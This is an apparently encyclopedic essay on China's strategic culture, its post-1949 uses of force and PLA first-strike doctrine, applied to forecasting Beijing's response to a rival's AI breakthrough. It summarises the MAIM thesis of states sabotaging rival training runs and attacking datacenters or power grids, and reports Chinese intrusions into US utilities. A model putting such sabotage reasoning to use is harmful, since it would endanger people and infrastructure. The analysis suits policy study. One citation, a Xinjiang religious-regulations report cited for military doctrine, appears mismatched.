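# China's strategic culture and record of using force as evidence for how it would respond to a rival's AI breakthrough

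## What is being predicted, and the terms needed

The People's Republic of China (PRC), which the Chinese Communist Party founded on 1 October 1949 and still rules, entered or began wars in 1950, 1962 and 1979 and has used force on a smaller scale several other times. Historians and political scientists have studied this record for decades. They have also searched Chinese military writings for evidence of a *strategic culture*, meaning lasting beliefs among a state's leaders about the nature of war, the enemy and the usefulness of force, by which they rank their options. More recently, people who write scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have used the same material. To write a scenario in which the United States pulls decisively ahead, they have to assume something about how Beijing would react, and there has been no earlier AI breakthrough of that size to learn from.

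### The forecasting question

The question is what China's leaders would do if they came to believe that a rival was about to gain a lasting advantage over them through AI. They could attack, sabotage, race, copy, bargain or wait, and they could do several of these at once. An attack could target the rival's datacenters or something else the rival values. Sabotage ranges from an insider corrupting training data to a cyberattack that wrecks a cooling system. Racing means spending more on China's own AI, copying means stealing or reverse-engineering the rival's, and bargaining means offering restraint in exchange for the rival's restraint. Leaders might wait if they expected the advantage to fade or saw nothing useful to do. The term *forcible response* covers only attack and sabotage, including destructive cyberattacks. It excludes espionage because copying a model leaves the original running.

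Beijing would be acting on a belief that a rival has made an AI breakthrough, and that belief could be wrong. In 1914 German leaders expected Russia to become too strong to defeat. They overestimated Russian growth, according to RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of first strikes for the U.S. Air Force, but the fear still helped push them into war. A forecast therefore needs both the probability that Beijing comes to hold the belief and the probability that it uses force if it does. If the first is 50 percent and the second is 10 percent, the probability of both is 5 percent. China's military history is useful almost entirely for estimating the second probability.

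Scenario writers need the second number because it affects what Washington should do. If Beijing would strike, an American lead brings a danger of war, and Washington has reason to protect its datacenters or to slow down. If Beijing would copy, the urgent task is to guard the models. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a phase of competition in which a single state is on the cusp of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and any account of that phase needs a guess about what the other state does next.

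*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the boldest prediction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They predict that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals will respond with preventive sabotage. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower dared strike because the other could destroy it in return. They argue that the leading state could dictate terms to everyone else if it kept control of its superintelligence, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Rivals can accept neither outcome, so they would escalate from espionage to covert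 sabotage of training runs, then to open cyberattacks on datacenters or power plants, physical strikes on datacenters, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical strikes are probably unnecessary because the earlier steps are easy enough. They hold that MAIM already describes relations between the AI superpowers, and they write that China "would not sit idle" during an American crash program to build superintelligence.

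### Preventive, preemptive, punitive, deterrent

Scholars of war call a war *preventive* when a state starts it because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later, though no attack on it is imminent. Israel's air raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 is the usual small-scale example. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Levy traced the motive to leaders' perception that their military power is declining relative to a rising adversary's, and to their fear of what follows. He expected the motive to vary with how fast leaders think they are declining, how far behind they expect to end up, how likely they think a future war is, and their chances of victory.

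*Preemption* means striking first because an enemy attack appears imminent. In June 1967 Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground because it believed its neighbors were about to attack. RAND calls this arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war in a century. By RAND's test, a preemptor wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. Preemption requires knowing what the enemy intends to do within days, and prevention requires forecasting what the enemy will be able to do years later.

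The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a 2008 report for the Pentagon, objects that academics themselves have trouble distinguishing preemption from preventive war, and that much of the distinction expresses a moral preference. The objection has some merit, because international law tolerates true preemption and usually condemns preventive attack, which gives governments a motive to call their attacks preemptive. The Israeli strike on Osirak also had features of both, since the threat was distant but Israel believed its chance to remove it would soon pass, a time pressure associated with preemption. RAND handles such cases by placing both motives on one continuum, which it calls anticipatory attack. The distinction is still worth keeping for a forecast about AI, because a training run doesn't pose the immediate threat of an army massing on the border. If a state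 had only ever struck to forestall an imminent invasion, its record would give little reason to expect an attack on a datacenter, whereas a habit of preventive war would give good reason to expect one.

A *punitive war* is a limited attack meant to teach an opponent and onlookers a lesson, followed by withdrawal. The American bombing of Libya in April 1986 was a very small-scale example. Washington blamed Libya for a nightclub bombing in West Berlin, and in response American aircraft hit targets around Tripoli and Benghazi in a single night, then flew home.

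*Deterrence* is the use of threats to keep an opponent from doing something it has not yet done. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary, and the Soviet Union never invaded. Deterrence is meant to avoid a fight but can lead to one, because a government that has made a public threat faces consequences if it backs down.

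RAND distinguishes all of this from opportunism, in which a state with offensive aims acts when its victim is weak or distracted.

### The record in outline

Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China’s Forbearance Has Limits*, a study for the U.S. National Defense University, review how China has used force since 1949. The main episodes in their account are these (the PLA is the People's Liberation Army, the armed forces of the Party):

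- 1950: The PLA enters the Korean War against American-led United Nations forces.
- 1954–55: The PLA shells Jinmen and Matzu, coastal islands in the hands of the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and captures Yijiangshan and the Dachen Islands.
- 1958: The PLA shells Jinmen again and tries to blockade it with artillery.
- 1962: The PLA attacks Indian forces along the disputed Himalayan border, then withdraws.
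- 1965–73: Chinese antiaircraft and construction units serve in North Vietnam under American bombing.
- 1969: Chinese troops ambush a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao (Damansky) Island in the Ussuri River.
- 1974: China seizes the rest of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam.
- 1979: The PLA invades northern Vietnam, then withdraws.
- 1988: Chinese frigates sink Vietnamese vessels at Johnson Reef in the Spratly Islands.
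- 1995–96: China fires unarmed missiles into waters off Taiwan and holds large exercises.

Their account stops in 2013. The deadliest clash since then took place in June 2020 in the Galwan valley, where Chinese and Indian soldiers fought mostly with clubs and stones. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China reported four deaths on its side.

Godwin and Miller find that the leaders' motives for war in these episodes were too varied to call all of them preemptive. The habit of doing so comes partly from the US National Security Strategy of 2002, which stretched "preemption" to cover preventive attack as well. It also comes partly from the PLA's use of surprise, though surprise doesn't explain why the leaders chose war. In 1950 Chinese troops surprised their enemy by crossing the Yalu River into Korea at night, and in 1979 Vietnam knew an attack was coming but not where or when.

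In 1950, on Godwin and Miller's reading, Beijing tried and failed to deter the United States from sending troops into North Korea, then fought to save a communist neighbor and keep American forces away from its own border, so the case combines failed deterrence with a preventive motive. Beijing described its 1979 invasion of Vietnam as punishment, and the intended audience included Moscow, Vietnam's patron. The seizure of the Paracels looks closer to opportunism, because South Vietnam was weak and American forces had left the country ten months earlier. The missiles of 1995 and 1996 were threats, aimed at empty water. Even the 1969 ambush, the one case in which Godwin and Miller think China may have risked a major war without warning its opponent, seems in their account to have been a show of defiance or a step toward friendship with Washington.

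Calling every Chinese use of force preemptive obscures differences that change the forecast. If China uses force to deter, we would expect loud warnings before any attack on an American AI project. If it attacks preventively, the worry would be the period just before the project succeeds. If it uses force to punish, it might strike a weaker target, perhaps after the breakthrough.

### Who decides

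"Beijing" here means a small number of people. The Chinese constitution gives the legislature the power to decide on war and peace, but in practice the Party's leaders decide. Swaine, a specialist on Chinese security policy, wrote in 2012 that the critical senior players in a crisis are the Party's general secretary and at least some other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of leaders at the top of the Party. He added that they may also confer in informal subgroups. The general secretary normally also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Outsiders have very little reliable information about what happens inside the Standing Committee or the Commission during a crisis.

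Formal titles can mislead about who holds power. In 1979 Deng Xiaoping was the dominant voice for war with Vietnam, while Hua Guofeng chaired both the Party and the Central Military Commission. *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*, from the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, points out that different people led the Party and the commission for more than a third of the time between 1981 and Xi Jinping's rise to general secretary in 2012. From 2002 to 2004, Hu Jintao led the Party while his predecessor, Jiang Zemin, still chaired the commission. General secretaries like Hu were first among equals and had to build a consensus.

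Xi holds both posts, and in 2026 he removed most of the commission's other members. In September the Politburo, the larger body from which the Standing Committee is drawn, expelled two top generals from the Party and the military. One of them, Zhang Youxia, had been Xi's deputy on the commission and was the most senior officer with combat experience, from the 1979 war. The expulsions left five of the commission's seven seats vacant, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). On 29 October the Party promoted Zhang Shengmin, a general whose work includes enforcing military discipline, to the Politburo. He is the commission's only member besides Xi, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). James Char, a Singapore-based scholar, told The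 Straits Times that he did not expect the commission to be full again before the Party congress in late 2027.

A forecast about China in the next year or two therefore depends largely on Xi and whoever briefs him. It is unclear whether this concentration of power makes China more or less likely to use force. Diplomats and analysts suspect that the purges have reduced the PLA's readiness for a complicated war, which would be a reason for caution. But there are also fewer senior officers left to object. *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, lists highly centralized decision-making under Xi among China's weaknesses in handling a crisis.

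### What past behavior can be evidence of

Forecasters who lack access to those few people tend to fall into *mirror imaging*, the error of assuming that a rival's leaders see and weigh a situation as one's own would. In September 1962, when Soviet nuclear missiles were already on their way to Cuba, American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put them there, partly because the step looked too risky to the Americans making the estimate. Forecasters would make the equivalent mistake about AI if they took for granted that Chinese leaders attach the same importance to AGI as Silicon Valley does, which CNAS doubts.

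One remedy is to start from what China has done before. A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. Ten uses of force in the 77 years since 1949 average about one every eight years, or about 13 percent for any given year. But a forecast of China's response to a rival's breakthrough needs a class containing every occasion on which Beijing saw a rival pulling ahead, including those on which it did nothing violent, and a list of uses of force omits those. Godwin and Miller describe one such case from 1991, when politicians in Taipei debated redefining the territory Taiwan claimed and Beijing only issued warnings. They also count the Vietnam deployment of the 1960s as stopping short of force, even though Chinese gunners were firing at American aircraft. With so few cases, reclassifying one changes the percentage noticeably.

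A percentage also doesn't explain anything, so researchers use other sources as well. Classical texts and military doctrine are evidence of habit, meaning what leaders and officers have learned to prefer before a particular crisis begins, but they cannot establish that anyone acted on those preferences. The detailed history of a single war is the best evidence of motive, because archives and memoirs sometimes show what leaders feared and which alternatives they rejected. But every war has causes peculiar to it. Data on all uses of force can show how often force is used and the conditions under which that frequency rises or falls, provided the conditions in the new case resemble the old ones. China's reactions to earlier American weapons are fewer but closer to the question, since they involve a rival's technology rather than a border or an island.

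The record of past intelligence forecasts is a different sort of evidence, because it can show how well outsiders have been able to predict Chinese decisions. If governments with spies, satellites and intercepted messages failed to foresee earlier Chinese attacks, an analyst working from published sources should treat any estimate of how China would respond to a rival's AI breakthrough as tentative, including an estimate that it would do nothing.

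## What studies of Chinese strategic culture found

Until the 1990s, most scholars of Chinese strategic thought held that it discouraged war. Confucius and his followers prized harmony, and Sunzi's *Art of War* praised the general who wins without a battle. The Great Wall seemed to show a preference for defense. Chinese leaders still describe their country this way, and Xi has said that China has never bullied others and never will. A forecaster who accepted this account would expect Beijing to avoid force against any rival, strong or weak.

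According to Ford's *Realpolitik with Chinese Characteristics* (2016), the historian Peter Perdue traces the idea that imperial China grew by cultural attraction rather than conquest to Chinese nationalists of the 1920s and 1930s, who wanted to stir up feeling against Japan. Western historians who trained in China in those years then brought the idea back to the West. Since the mid-1990s many scholars have given up this pacifist view, but they haven't agreed on what should replace it.

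### A preference for force beneath Confucian language

The main challenge came from the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, in *Cultural Realism*, which appeared in 1995 and again as an e-book in 2020. Johnston asked whether China had a single strategic culture that lasted for centuries and, if so, whether it affected what governments did. To make the idea testable, he put the beliefs that make up a strategic culture as three questions:

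- Is war a normal part of human affairs, or an aberration?
- Is conflict with an enemy zero-sum, so that whatever one side gains the other loses?
- Does force work?

The answers imply a ranking of options. Someone who thinks that war is constant, enemies are implacable and force is effective should put attack first, static defense second and accommodation (such as a peace treaty) last, while someone who thinks the opposite should reverse the order. If the ranking changed from one text to the next, Johnston would have to conclude that no single strategic culture existed.

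He looked for the ranking in the Seven Military Classics, which include the *Art of War* and formed the core of Chinese military education from the eleventh century on. Some date from about 500 BC. He used cognitive mapping, which charts a writer's claims about cause and effect, to see what each writer thought would make a state safe. He also studied the texts' recurring metaphors and key words.

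Johnston found two sets of preferences. In the first, which he named Confucian-Mencian after Confucius and his follower Mencius, good government secures the state and force is an "inauspicious" last resort. In the second, which he named *parabellum* after the Latin maxim "if you want peace, prepare for war," the world is dangerous, enemies are threatening by nature, and a state becomes safe by defeating them. Writers who praised benevolence seldom explained how it would stop an enemy, and several of them placed it in a golden age of sage kings. Their practical advice was mostly about fighting. Johnston concluded that the Confucian passages were an "idealized discourse" and that the parabellum preferences were the ones strategists used.

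Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, argues that Western readers have made too much of one line in Sunzi, the advice to subdue the enemy without fighting. The line comes in the third of thirteen chapters, and most of the book is about preparing for battles and fighting them cleverly. Sunzi did rank outwitting an enemy and breaking up his alliances above open battle, and he put besieging cities last. His reasons were that a long campaign exhausts the army and impoverishes the people at home.

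Johnston then tested whether the preferences in the texts showed up in policy. He applied the same techniques to memorials in which Ming dynasty (1368–1644) officials argued about how to respond to Mongol attacks from the north and west. The officials tended to share the parabellum ranking and treated fortifications and peace treaties as temporary fixes. The Ming also acted more aggressively toward the Mongols when it had a clear military advantage.

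Johnston later found the same ranking in four texts Mao wrote between 1936 and 1957. Mao valued retreat as a way to tire an enemy before a counterattack, and for the final push against the Nationalists he wanted to outnumber them three or four to one. He seems to have rejected the ideal of winning without fighting. Guo Huaruo, the Party's leading interpreter of Sunzi, dismissed it as un-Marxist, arguing that class enemies would not give up unless forced to.

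### What flexibility implies about a stronger rival

The preference for attack in the parabellum texts depends on the balance of strength. The texts contain the principle of *quan bian*, which Johnston translates as absolute flexibility. Under this principle, a strategist should watch the balance and let no fixed rule, moral or military, dictate the response. Attack is the best choice when the balance is favorable, but when it is unfavorable the strategist should defend or make concessions and use the time to grow stronger.

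Johnston's theory therefore gives little support to a forecast that China would strike a United States that had pulled decisively ahead. A Chinese leader who thought as the Ming officials did would avoid a fight he expected to lose, but he would not regard the quiet as peace and would use the time to catch up. Citing Johnston for China's "preference for offensive uses of force" without the condition he attached to it reverses the meaning of his theory.

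This implication is less comforting for two reasons. First, a country that is weaker overall can still be stronger in a particular place. Mao wrote in 1947 that the PLA, though weaker than the Nationalists overall, could be absolutely superior in each particular campaign. China fought the United States in 1950 and ambushed Soviet troops in 1969, though both opponents were far stronger on paper. "Weak" in Johnston's theory therefore has to mean weak at the place and time of the attack, which a table of national power doesn't show. Second, waiting makes sense only if time is likely to help. The Ming officials faced a balance of power that shifted in both directions. *Quan bian* gives no clear guidance to a leader who expects a rival's lead to become permanent, because flexibility is compatible both with accepting a lesser place and with gambling before the gap widens.

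Ford, a former US diplomat and naval intelligence officer who was working for the Senate when he wrote, applies much the same logic to the PRC. He describes its strategic culture as realist at its core and Confucian on the surface. He takes Deng Xiaoping's advice to bide time and build up capabilities as evidence that caution was a tactic for a period of weakness. He points to relations with Japan, which were friendly in the 1970s and 1980s, when Japan was rising and China had much to learn from it, and turned hostile in the 1990s, when Japan stagnated. He also notes that China pushed into the South China Sea after the 2008 financial crisis had weakened the United States.

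Ford thinks the Party's moral claims can still be dangerous. The Party bases its right to rule partly on its virtue and on restoring China's rank after past humiliations, so it has trouble admitting error or accepting a compromise that looks like submission. Ford thinks Beijing might go to war over a mere declaration of independence by Taiwan, which a purely calculating government would not do. On his account, China would usually be cautious toward a much stronger rival, but less reliably so where the Party's standing was at stake.

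### Offense understood as defense

In *China and Strategic Culture*, a study for the US Army War College, Scobell (2002) disputes Johnston's view that the Confucian tradition is only talk. He argues that both traditions affect decisions and that together they produce a "cult of defense." He writes that Chinese leaders and officers sincerely believe that their civilization loves peace, has never sought to dominate others, and fights only when attacked. They also assume that any war China fights is just, that threats at home are as dangerous as threats from abroad, and that national unification is a core value. Because they are sure that China is peaceful, leaders who hold these beliefs can see almost any attack they order as self-defense.

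Scobell cites, for example, a Chinese military scholar who maintained that nearly all of the 3,700 to 4,000 wars of the dynasties were civil wars or wars of unification, and that all eight Chinese "military actions" since 1949 were self-defense. He also cites a favorite saying of Mao's, that China will not attack unless someone attacks it first. Marshal Xu Xiangqian repeated the saying in a 1980 interview in which he also discussed Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia, which had set off China's attack on Vietnam the year before. Xu invoked this rule about self-defense even though Vietnam had invaded a third country. The PLA's governing concept, active defense, also allows an attack to be described as defensive, since on Scobell's reading it can cover even a preemptive strike.

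In a later article, *Strategic Culture and China*, Scobell (2005) wrote that Chinese leaders do not use force lightly but are prone to think that a calculated risk is worth taking. They expect to control escalation by limiting the scale, area and timing of an attack. They judge the result by its effect on the overall political situation, so they can count a battle with heavy losses as a success if it deters an opponent for a few years.

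These habits would make a stronger rival less safe than Johnston's theory implies, because weakness restrains a leader less if he believes he can keep the fight small. Scobell adds that leaders act on their image of the other side's strategic culture. He found that Chinese strategists tended to see the United States as expansionist, prone to conflict and obsessed with technology. Someone with that image would more readily see an American advance as preparation to attack.

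Much of the 2002 study's evidence that these beliefs are sincere comes from defense white papers, interviews and speeches, which officials wrote or gave partly to reassure foreigners. Scobell also concedes that leaders of most countries think they use force defensively. He believes this conviction is unusually strong in China, but confirming that would require the same study of other countries.

The political scientist Huiyun Feng relied even more heavily on leaders' words. In a 2007 book, she coded Chinese leaders' statements for how hostile the leaders thought the political world was and how much they favored cooperation. According to Ford, one of her critics, she found a mixture of parabellum and Confucian beliefs that varied by leader. Mao was a realist in her results, while Deng leaned toward Confucianism. Feng concluded that China is a "defensive" realist, meaning it seeks security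 but not expansion, and that nonviolence is a key characteristic of its strategic culture. If she is right, a stronger rival that did not threaten China would have little to fear from it, and a forecast of China's response would depend a good deal on who led the country.

Ford objects that Feng took officials at their word and mistook Confucian rhetoric for Confucian belief. This is a serious problem for any method based on public statements, and Ford runs into a version of it himself when he reads a long-term plan into Deng's remark about biding time. Even if Feng had measured the leaders' beliefs correctly, those beliefs would be limited evidence of how they would act because, as Scobell argues, a leader can sincerely think of himself as peaceful and still order an attack.

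### Punish and withdraw

Stevens, of Oxford and The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, returned to the Military Classics in 2026 to study how China fights once it has decided to. Most of their writers advised striking first, suddenly and with overwhelming force, and many warned against long wars. Stevens sees the same method in three of the PRC's uses of force: the border war with India in 1962, the ambush of Soviet troops in 1969 and the invasion of Vietnam in 1979. In each case, Beijing launched a surprise attack to punish its opponent, said it was acting in self-defense and then pulled back, though it kept Aksai Chin, part of the territory it disputed with India. Stevens treats the seizures of islands and reefs in the South China Sea separately, as opportunism.

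Of the three opponents, only the Soviet Union was plainly stronger than China. By Stevens's account, the PLA therefore chose to fight on an island in a frozen river, away from the plains that favored Soviet tanks, and retreated when the Soviets brought up their full firepower. The plan was to teach the Soviets a bitter lesson but to "fight no battle unless victory is certain." Stevens thinks Beijing probably weighs how much an enemy can hurt it over time and how far the fighting might spread.

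The pattern he describes suggests that if China did use force against a stronger rival, the attack would be small and sudden, at a spot where the rival could not use its main strengths. The usual warning signs, such as troop movements and a diplomatic crisis, might be missing. But in all three cases Beijing was responding to something specific a neighbor had done, not merely to a distant power getting ahead. The triggers were Indian outposts in the Himalayas, a Soviet buildup on the border, and Vietnam's alliance with Moscow and invasion of Cambodia.

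The pattern is also more useful for sorting past cases than for predicting new ones, because Stevens can call a fight punishment if China leaves afterward and opportunism if it stays. The Korean War fits neither description, since China fought there for almost three years.

### From old books to living leaders

All these studies raise the question of how a book from the fourth century BC could influence someone in the Politburo. Johnston had some evidence of such influence on Mao. In a school note from 1913, years before he read Lenin or the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, Mao seems to have paraphrased one of the Seven Military Classics on the need to kill to save lives. His two best-known works on strategy refer to Sunzi four times, always in connection with flexibility. But Lenin and Clausewitz also taught that force decides political conflicts, and by the 1930s Mao had absorbed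 both. Johnston admitted that the evidence was spotty and that he could hardly separate the Chinese influence from the European ones.

The evidence for Xi is thinner. Stevens notes that Xi has echoed Sunzi's opening line, that war is a matter of vital importance to the state, and that one of the classics was on the bookshelf he displayed to the public. Mahnken writes in *Secrecy and stratagem* that the PLA has published a book contrasting Chinese strategic culture with the Western kind. This shows that Chinese leaders and officers know the texts, but not that the texts changed their decisions. Leaders may well choose a policy first and find a quotation to support it afterward. Stevens concedes that nobody can establish the causal link in the closed politics of the Xi era, and Scobell called causality the missing link in many such studies, including his own.

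Defenders can answer that a leader need not have read the classics. Chinese children grow up with novels, plays and legends full of ancient wars, and Scobell thinks these shape people's values for life. Mao loved the novels set in the Three Kingdoms period. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nearly everyone in China knows the stories, so there is no comparison group of leaders who don't.

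### Whether the theory can be wrong

Johnston designed his study to correct the approach of the scholars who coined the term "strategic culture" in the 1970s. Their definition included behavior, so anything a country did counted as evidence of its culture. Scobell parodies this reasoning as "Chinese act like this because this is how Chinese act." Johnston separated ideas from behavior so that he could test whether ideas predicted behavior.

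In *Strategic culture as context* (1999), Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, defended the older school against Johnston, whom he compared to a doctor who thinks that body and mind are entirely separate. People carry the culture they grew up in into everything they do, he argued, so there is no culture-free behavior against which to measure its effect. In his view, culture gives actions their meaning rather than acting as a separate cause. Gray admitted that his early work had been careless about causes and at times close to circular. His position offers little to a forecaster, even if it is right about culture, because an interpretation that fits whatever happens can't be used to estimate probabilities beforehand, though it can help make sense of a decision afterward.

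Johnston's own work is somewhat open to the criticism he made. He tended to treat advice to show restraint as a response to weakness, so he did not count cautious memorials as evidence against a preference for force. He also classed Ming attacks on Mongols raiding inside Ming territory as offensive, though most people would call them defensive. And the Ming may have been weak partly because its officials disliked spending money on soldiers. If so, a cultural dislike of war helped produce the weakness that Johnston used to explain their caution.

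The theory would still be hard to defend if China repeatedly attacked where it was weaker, or grew much stronger without becoming more willing to use force. The cult of defense is harder to contradict, because Scobell says that leaders can justify almost any use of force. With a full list of crises, though, one can check his claim that they are quick to resort to force in a crisis.

### Chinese, or ordinary realpolitik?

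The parabellum ranking may not be especially Chinese. Ford remarks that Deng's advice to bide one's time would also suit an American cowboy. Many theorists of international relations hold that, because no world government protects them, all states become more coercive as they get stronger and more accommodating as they get weaker. Johnston acknowledged that this structural theory and his cultural one make nearly the same predictions about China.

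Johnston defended the ranking by arguing that it had survived enormous changes in China's surroundings, from the Ming frontier to the Cold War, and had persisted into the 1980s and 1990s, when China faced less danger than at any time since 1949. If danger had produced the hard-nosed outlook, the outlook should have softened as the danger receded. This is a fair point against theories in which states respond mainly to threats, but it is weaker against the version in which states become more assertive as their means grow, because China's means were growing quickly in those decades.

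Both theories imply that China would show restraint toward a much stronger rival, so a forecaster doesn't need to settle the dispute on that point. The dispute does affect which cases are relevant. If China behaves like other great powers, forecasters can also learn from how Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union reacted to rivals who were pulling ahead, which gives them many more cases. Otherwise, they can use only the Chinese cases. Johnston leaned toward the first view, concluding that countries' strategic cultures may differ less than people who use the concept tend to think.

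In *Caveat Emptor*, a set of slides for a talk, Johnston (2023) grants that studying another country's strategic culture is a useful check on mirror imaging, the assumption that the other side thinks as one does oneself. But he warns against the opposite mistake, "maximum difference imaging," which means assuming that the other side's leaders think as unlike oneself as possible. He considers the United States and China especially prone to it. Americans commonly credit the Chinese with a gift for deception and very long-term planning, and Henry Kissinger explained Chinese strategy through the board game Go. In China, the common stereotype is that Americans seek domination while the Chinese are peaceful by nature. Such ideas spread easily because the claim that culture drives strategy is what Stone, Twomey and Lavoy call a "folk theorem" that officials and casual observers find compelling.

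Johnston cautions that a country can contain several strategic cultures at once. In China he sees elements of a militarist culture that views conflict as everywhere and always zero-sum, a more ordinary realpolitik, and a liberal outlook that trusts trade and international institutions to limit conflict. Whichever is dominant now could be displaced, and it might resemble the analyst's own. He also advises against naming a strategic culture after a nation. He prefers to attribute a set of beliefs to the PRC's present decision-makers, since their successors might not share them.

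## Striking first in Chinese military doctrine

PLA officers study modern doctrine on how to fight, and outsiders can read some of it. Officers learn that China never strikes first, but also that the side that seizes the initiative early usually wins. PLA writers reconcile these ideas partly through what they count as the enemy's first blow. A loose enough definition would let China fire first and still call it a response.

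### Active defense

Mao set out the idea of *active defense* in 1936, after the Red Army had barely survived a series of Nationalist encirclement campaigns. He argued that a passive defender loses by trying to hold every position, while an active defender gives ground, lets the attacker tire, and then counterattacks and goes on the offensive. He illustrated this with a scene from the novel *Water Margin*, in which a drill master rushes at the hero Lin Chong, who steps back, spots an opening and knocks him down with one blow.

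In the same work, Mao used the phrase *houfa zhiren* to describe famous old battles in which the weaker side yielded first and won later. It translates roughly as "act later and control the other side." The phrase reverses a saying in the official history of the Han dynasty that whoever acts first controls others and whoever acts late falls under their control.

Mao was advising a weak army that was already at war. After 1949, "active defense" also became a statement about when the PRC would go to war, much like his saying that China will not attack unless someone attacks it first. The Party's leaders use documents called military strategic guidelines to tell the PLA what kind of war to prepare for. They have changed the guidelines several times, notably after the 1991 Gulf War, but have always kept active defense. In a 2015 white paper, the government told the PLA to prepare for "informationized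 local wars," meaning limited wars in which sensors and networks matter most, and to give more attention to the sea. It described active defense as defense at the strategic level combined with offense at the operational and tactical levels. For example, a country that bombs an invader's airfields is attacking in a particular battle while defending itself in the war as a whole.

### The political first shot

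The best-known PLA writing on striking first is in a series of textbooks titled *Science of Military Strategy*. The Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research institute, produced the 2001 and 2013 editions. The National Defense University, which trains senior commanders, produced the 2020 edition. The Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* describes that edition as a core textbook for senior officers on planning and conducting war. Because different institutions produced the 2013 and 2020 editions, a difference between them may reflect the institutions' separate views rather than a change in PLA thinking.

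The 2001 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, edited by Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi, denies that *houfa zhiren* (striking only after the enemy has struck) means waiting passively to be hit. It distinguishes a political first shot from a tactical one. It argues that a country or organization that violates another country's sovereignty or territorial integrity has fired the political first shot, which gives the victim the right to fire the tactical one. By this logic, the PLA could launch the first missile of a war and still count as striking second.

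So a political act can count as the enemy's first shot, at least in this textbook. The obvious case is Taiwan, which could declare independence without using force. China's legislature wrote much the same idea into the Anti-Secession Law of 2005, which authorizes "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if the possibilities for peaceful unification run out.

The later editions keep active defense but revise the strategy around it. In 2013 the Academy's strategists wanted to extend the defense across an arc covering the western Pacific and the northern Indian Ocean, because China had acquired interests far from its coast. They thought the most dangerous war China could face, though an unlikely one, was a war started by a hegemonic power to interrupt China's rise. The United States is the obvious candidate, which would make it the attacker in this scenario. According to Jamestown, the 2020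 edition adds detail on the strategic guidelines, major operations, wartime political work and the military use of AI.

Chinese doctrine also allows preemption in the ordinary sense. According to a passage on active defense in the Project 2049 Institute's *Chinese Religious Regulations in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region* (2015), China may use force first if an enemy is clearly preparing to strike at its sovereignty, territory or core interests. This condition is narrower than the political first shot because it requires that the enemy be preparing an attack.

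An American company training a powerful model violates nobody's territory, so it falls outside the examples PLA writers give of a first shot. But Chinese documents now refer to protecting "sovereignty, security and development interests," and a 2020 revision of the National Defense Law made a threat to development interests a ground for mobilization. An official who wanted to call an American AI breakthrough a first shot could probably use this language to do so. So doctrine would do little to stop leaders who had already decided to attack, though it gives them no reason to attack.

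### Conventional, nuclear, space and cyber

PLA writers want the opening battles of a conventional war to be fast and decisive, because they expect those battles to settle who has the initiative. They worry most about an enemy with better weapons who needs time to bring forces across an ocean. Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, explains how the PLA hopes to beat such an enemy. American forces get much of their power from being networked, so each part depends on the others. The PLA would attack the links, such as satellite communications and supply systems, rather than fight ship against ship. This would leave American ships and aircraft unable to work together. Chinese scholars call this "systems destruction warfare." It works best early, before the enemy has dispersed or built backups.

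Nuclear weapons come under a much stricter rule. On the day of its first nuclear test, 16 October 1964, China pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. Officers have still argued about the pledge's limits. The Academy's strategists wrote in 2013 that China could launch once it had confirmed that enemy nuclear missiles were on their way, before they landed, and that this would be consistent with no first use. A 2004 manual for the PLA's missile force discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear *threats* if a stronger enemy menaces targets such as nuclear power stations with conventional weapons. Neither text permits the PLA to start a nuclear war or applies to a rival's AI laboratory.

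China has made no comparable pledge for space or cyberspace, and PLA writers stress early action there more than in any other domain. They value attacks on satellites as a way to blind and deafen an opponent at the start of a war. Cyberattacks have to be prepared in peacetime, since an attacker who waits for war to look for a way into a power grid will probably be too late. PLA writers therefore want to identify targets in an opponent's critical infrastructure in advance. The 2013 edition also points out that spying on a network and attacking it use much the same techniques, so an intruder can switch quickly from one to the other.

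China's practice seems to match these texts. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport operators in the United States, apparently to be able to disrupt their operations in a crisis or war. Gaining such access in advance is the part of Chinese doctrine closest to the covert sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict. A datacenter needs power and cooling, and access to a utility's network could give Beijing a way to interrupt both. But the texts describe preparing for war and do not recommend using the access in peacetime to hold back a competitor. Using it would also usually reveal it.

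### War control

PLA writers favor seizing the initiative, but they also have a body of theory on keeping wars small, which they call *war control*. The 2001 textbook has a chapter on it. War control begins before any fighting, with efforts to prevent or settle a crisis. If war comes anyway, leaders should limit its aims and choose targets, weapons and areas of fighting to match, then end it on favorable terms while they still can. The Party is supposed to direct all of this closely. The 2015 white paper also calls for the armed forces to control major crises and handle possible "chain reactions."

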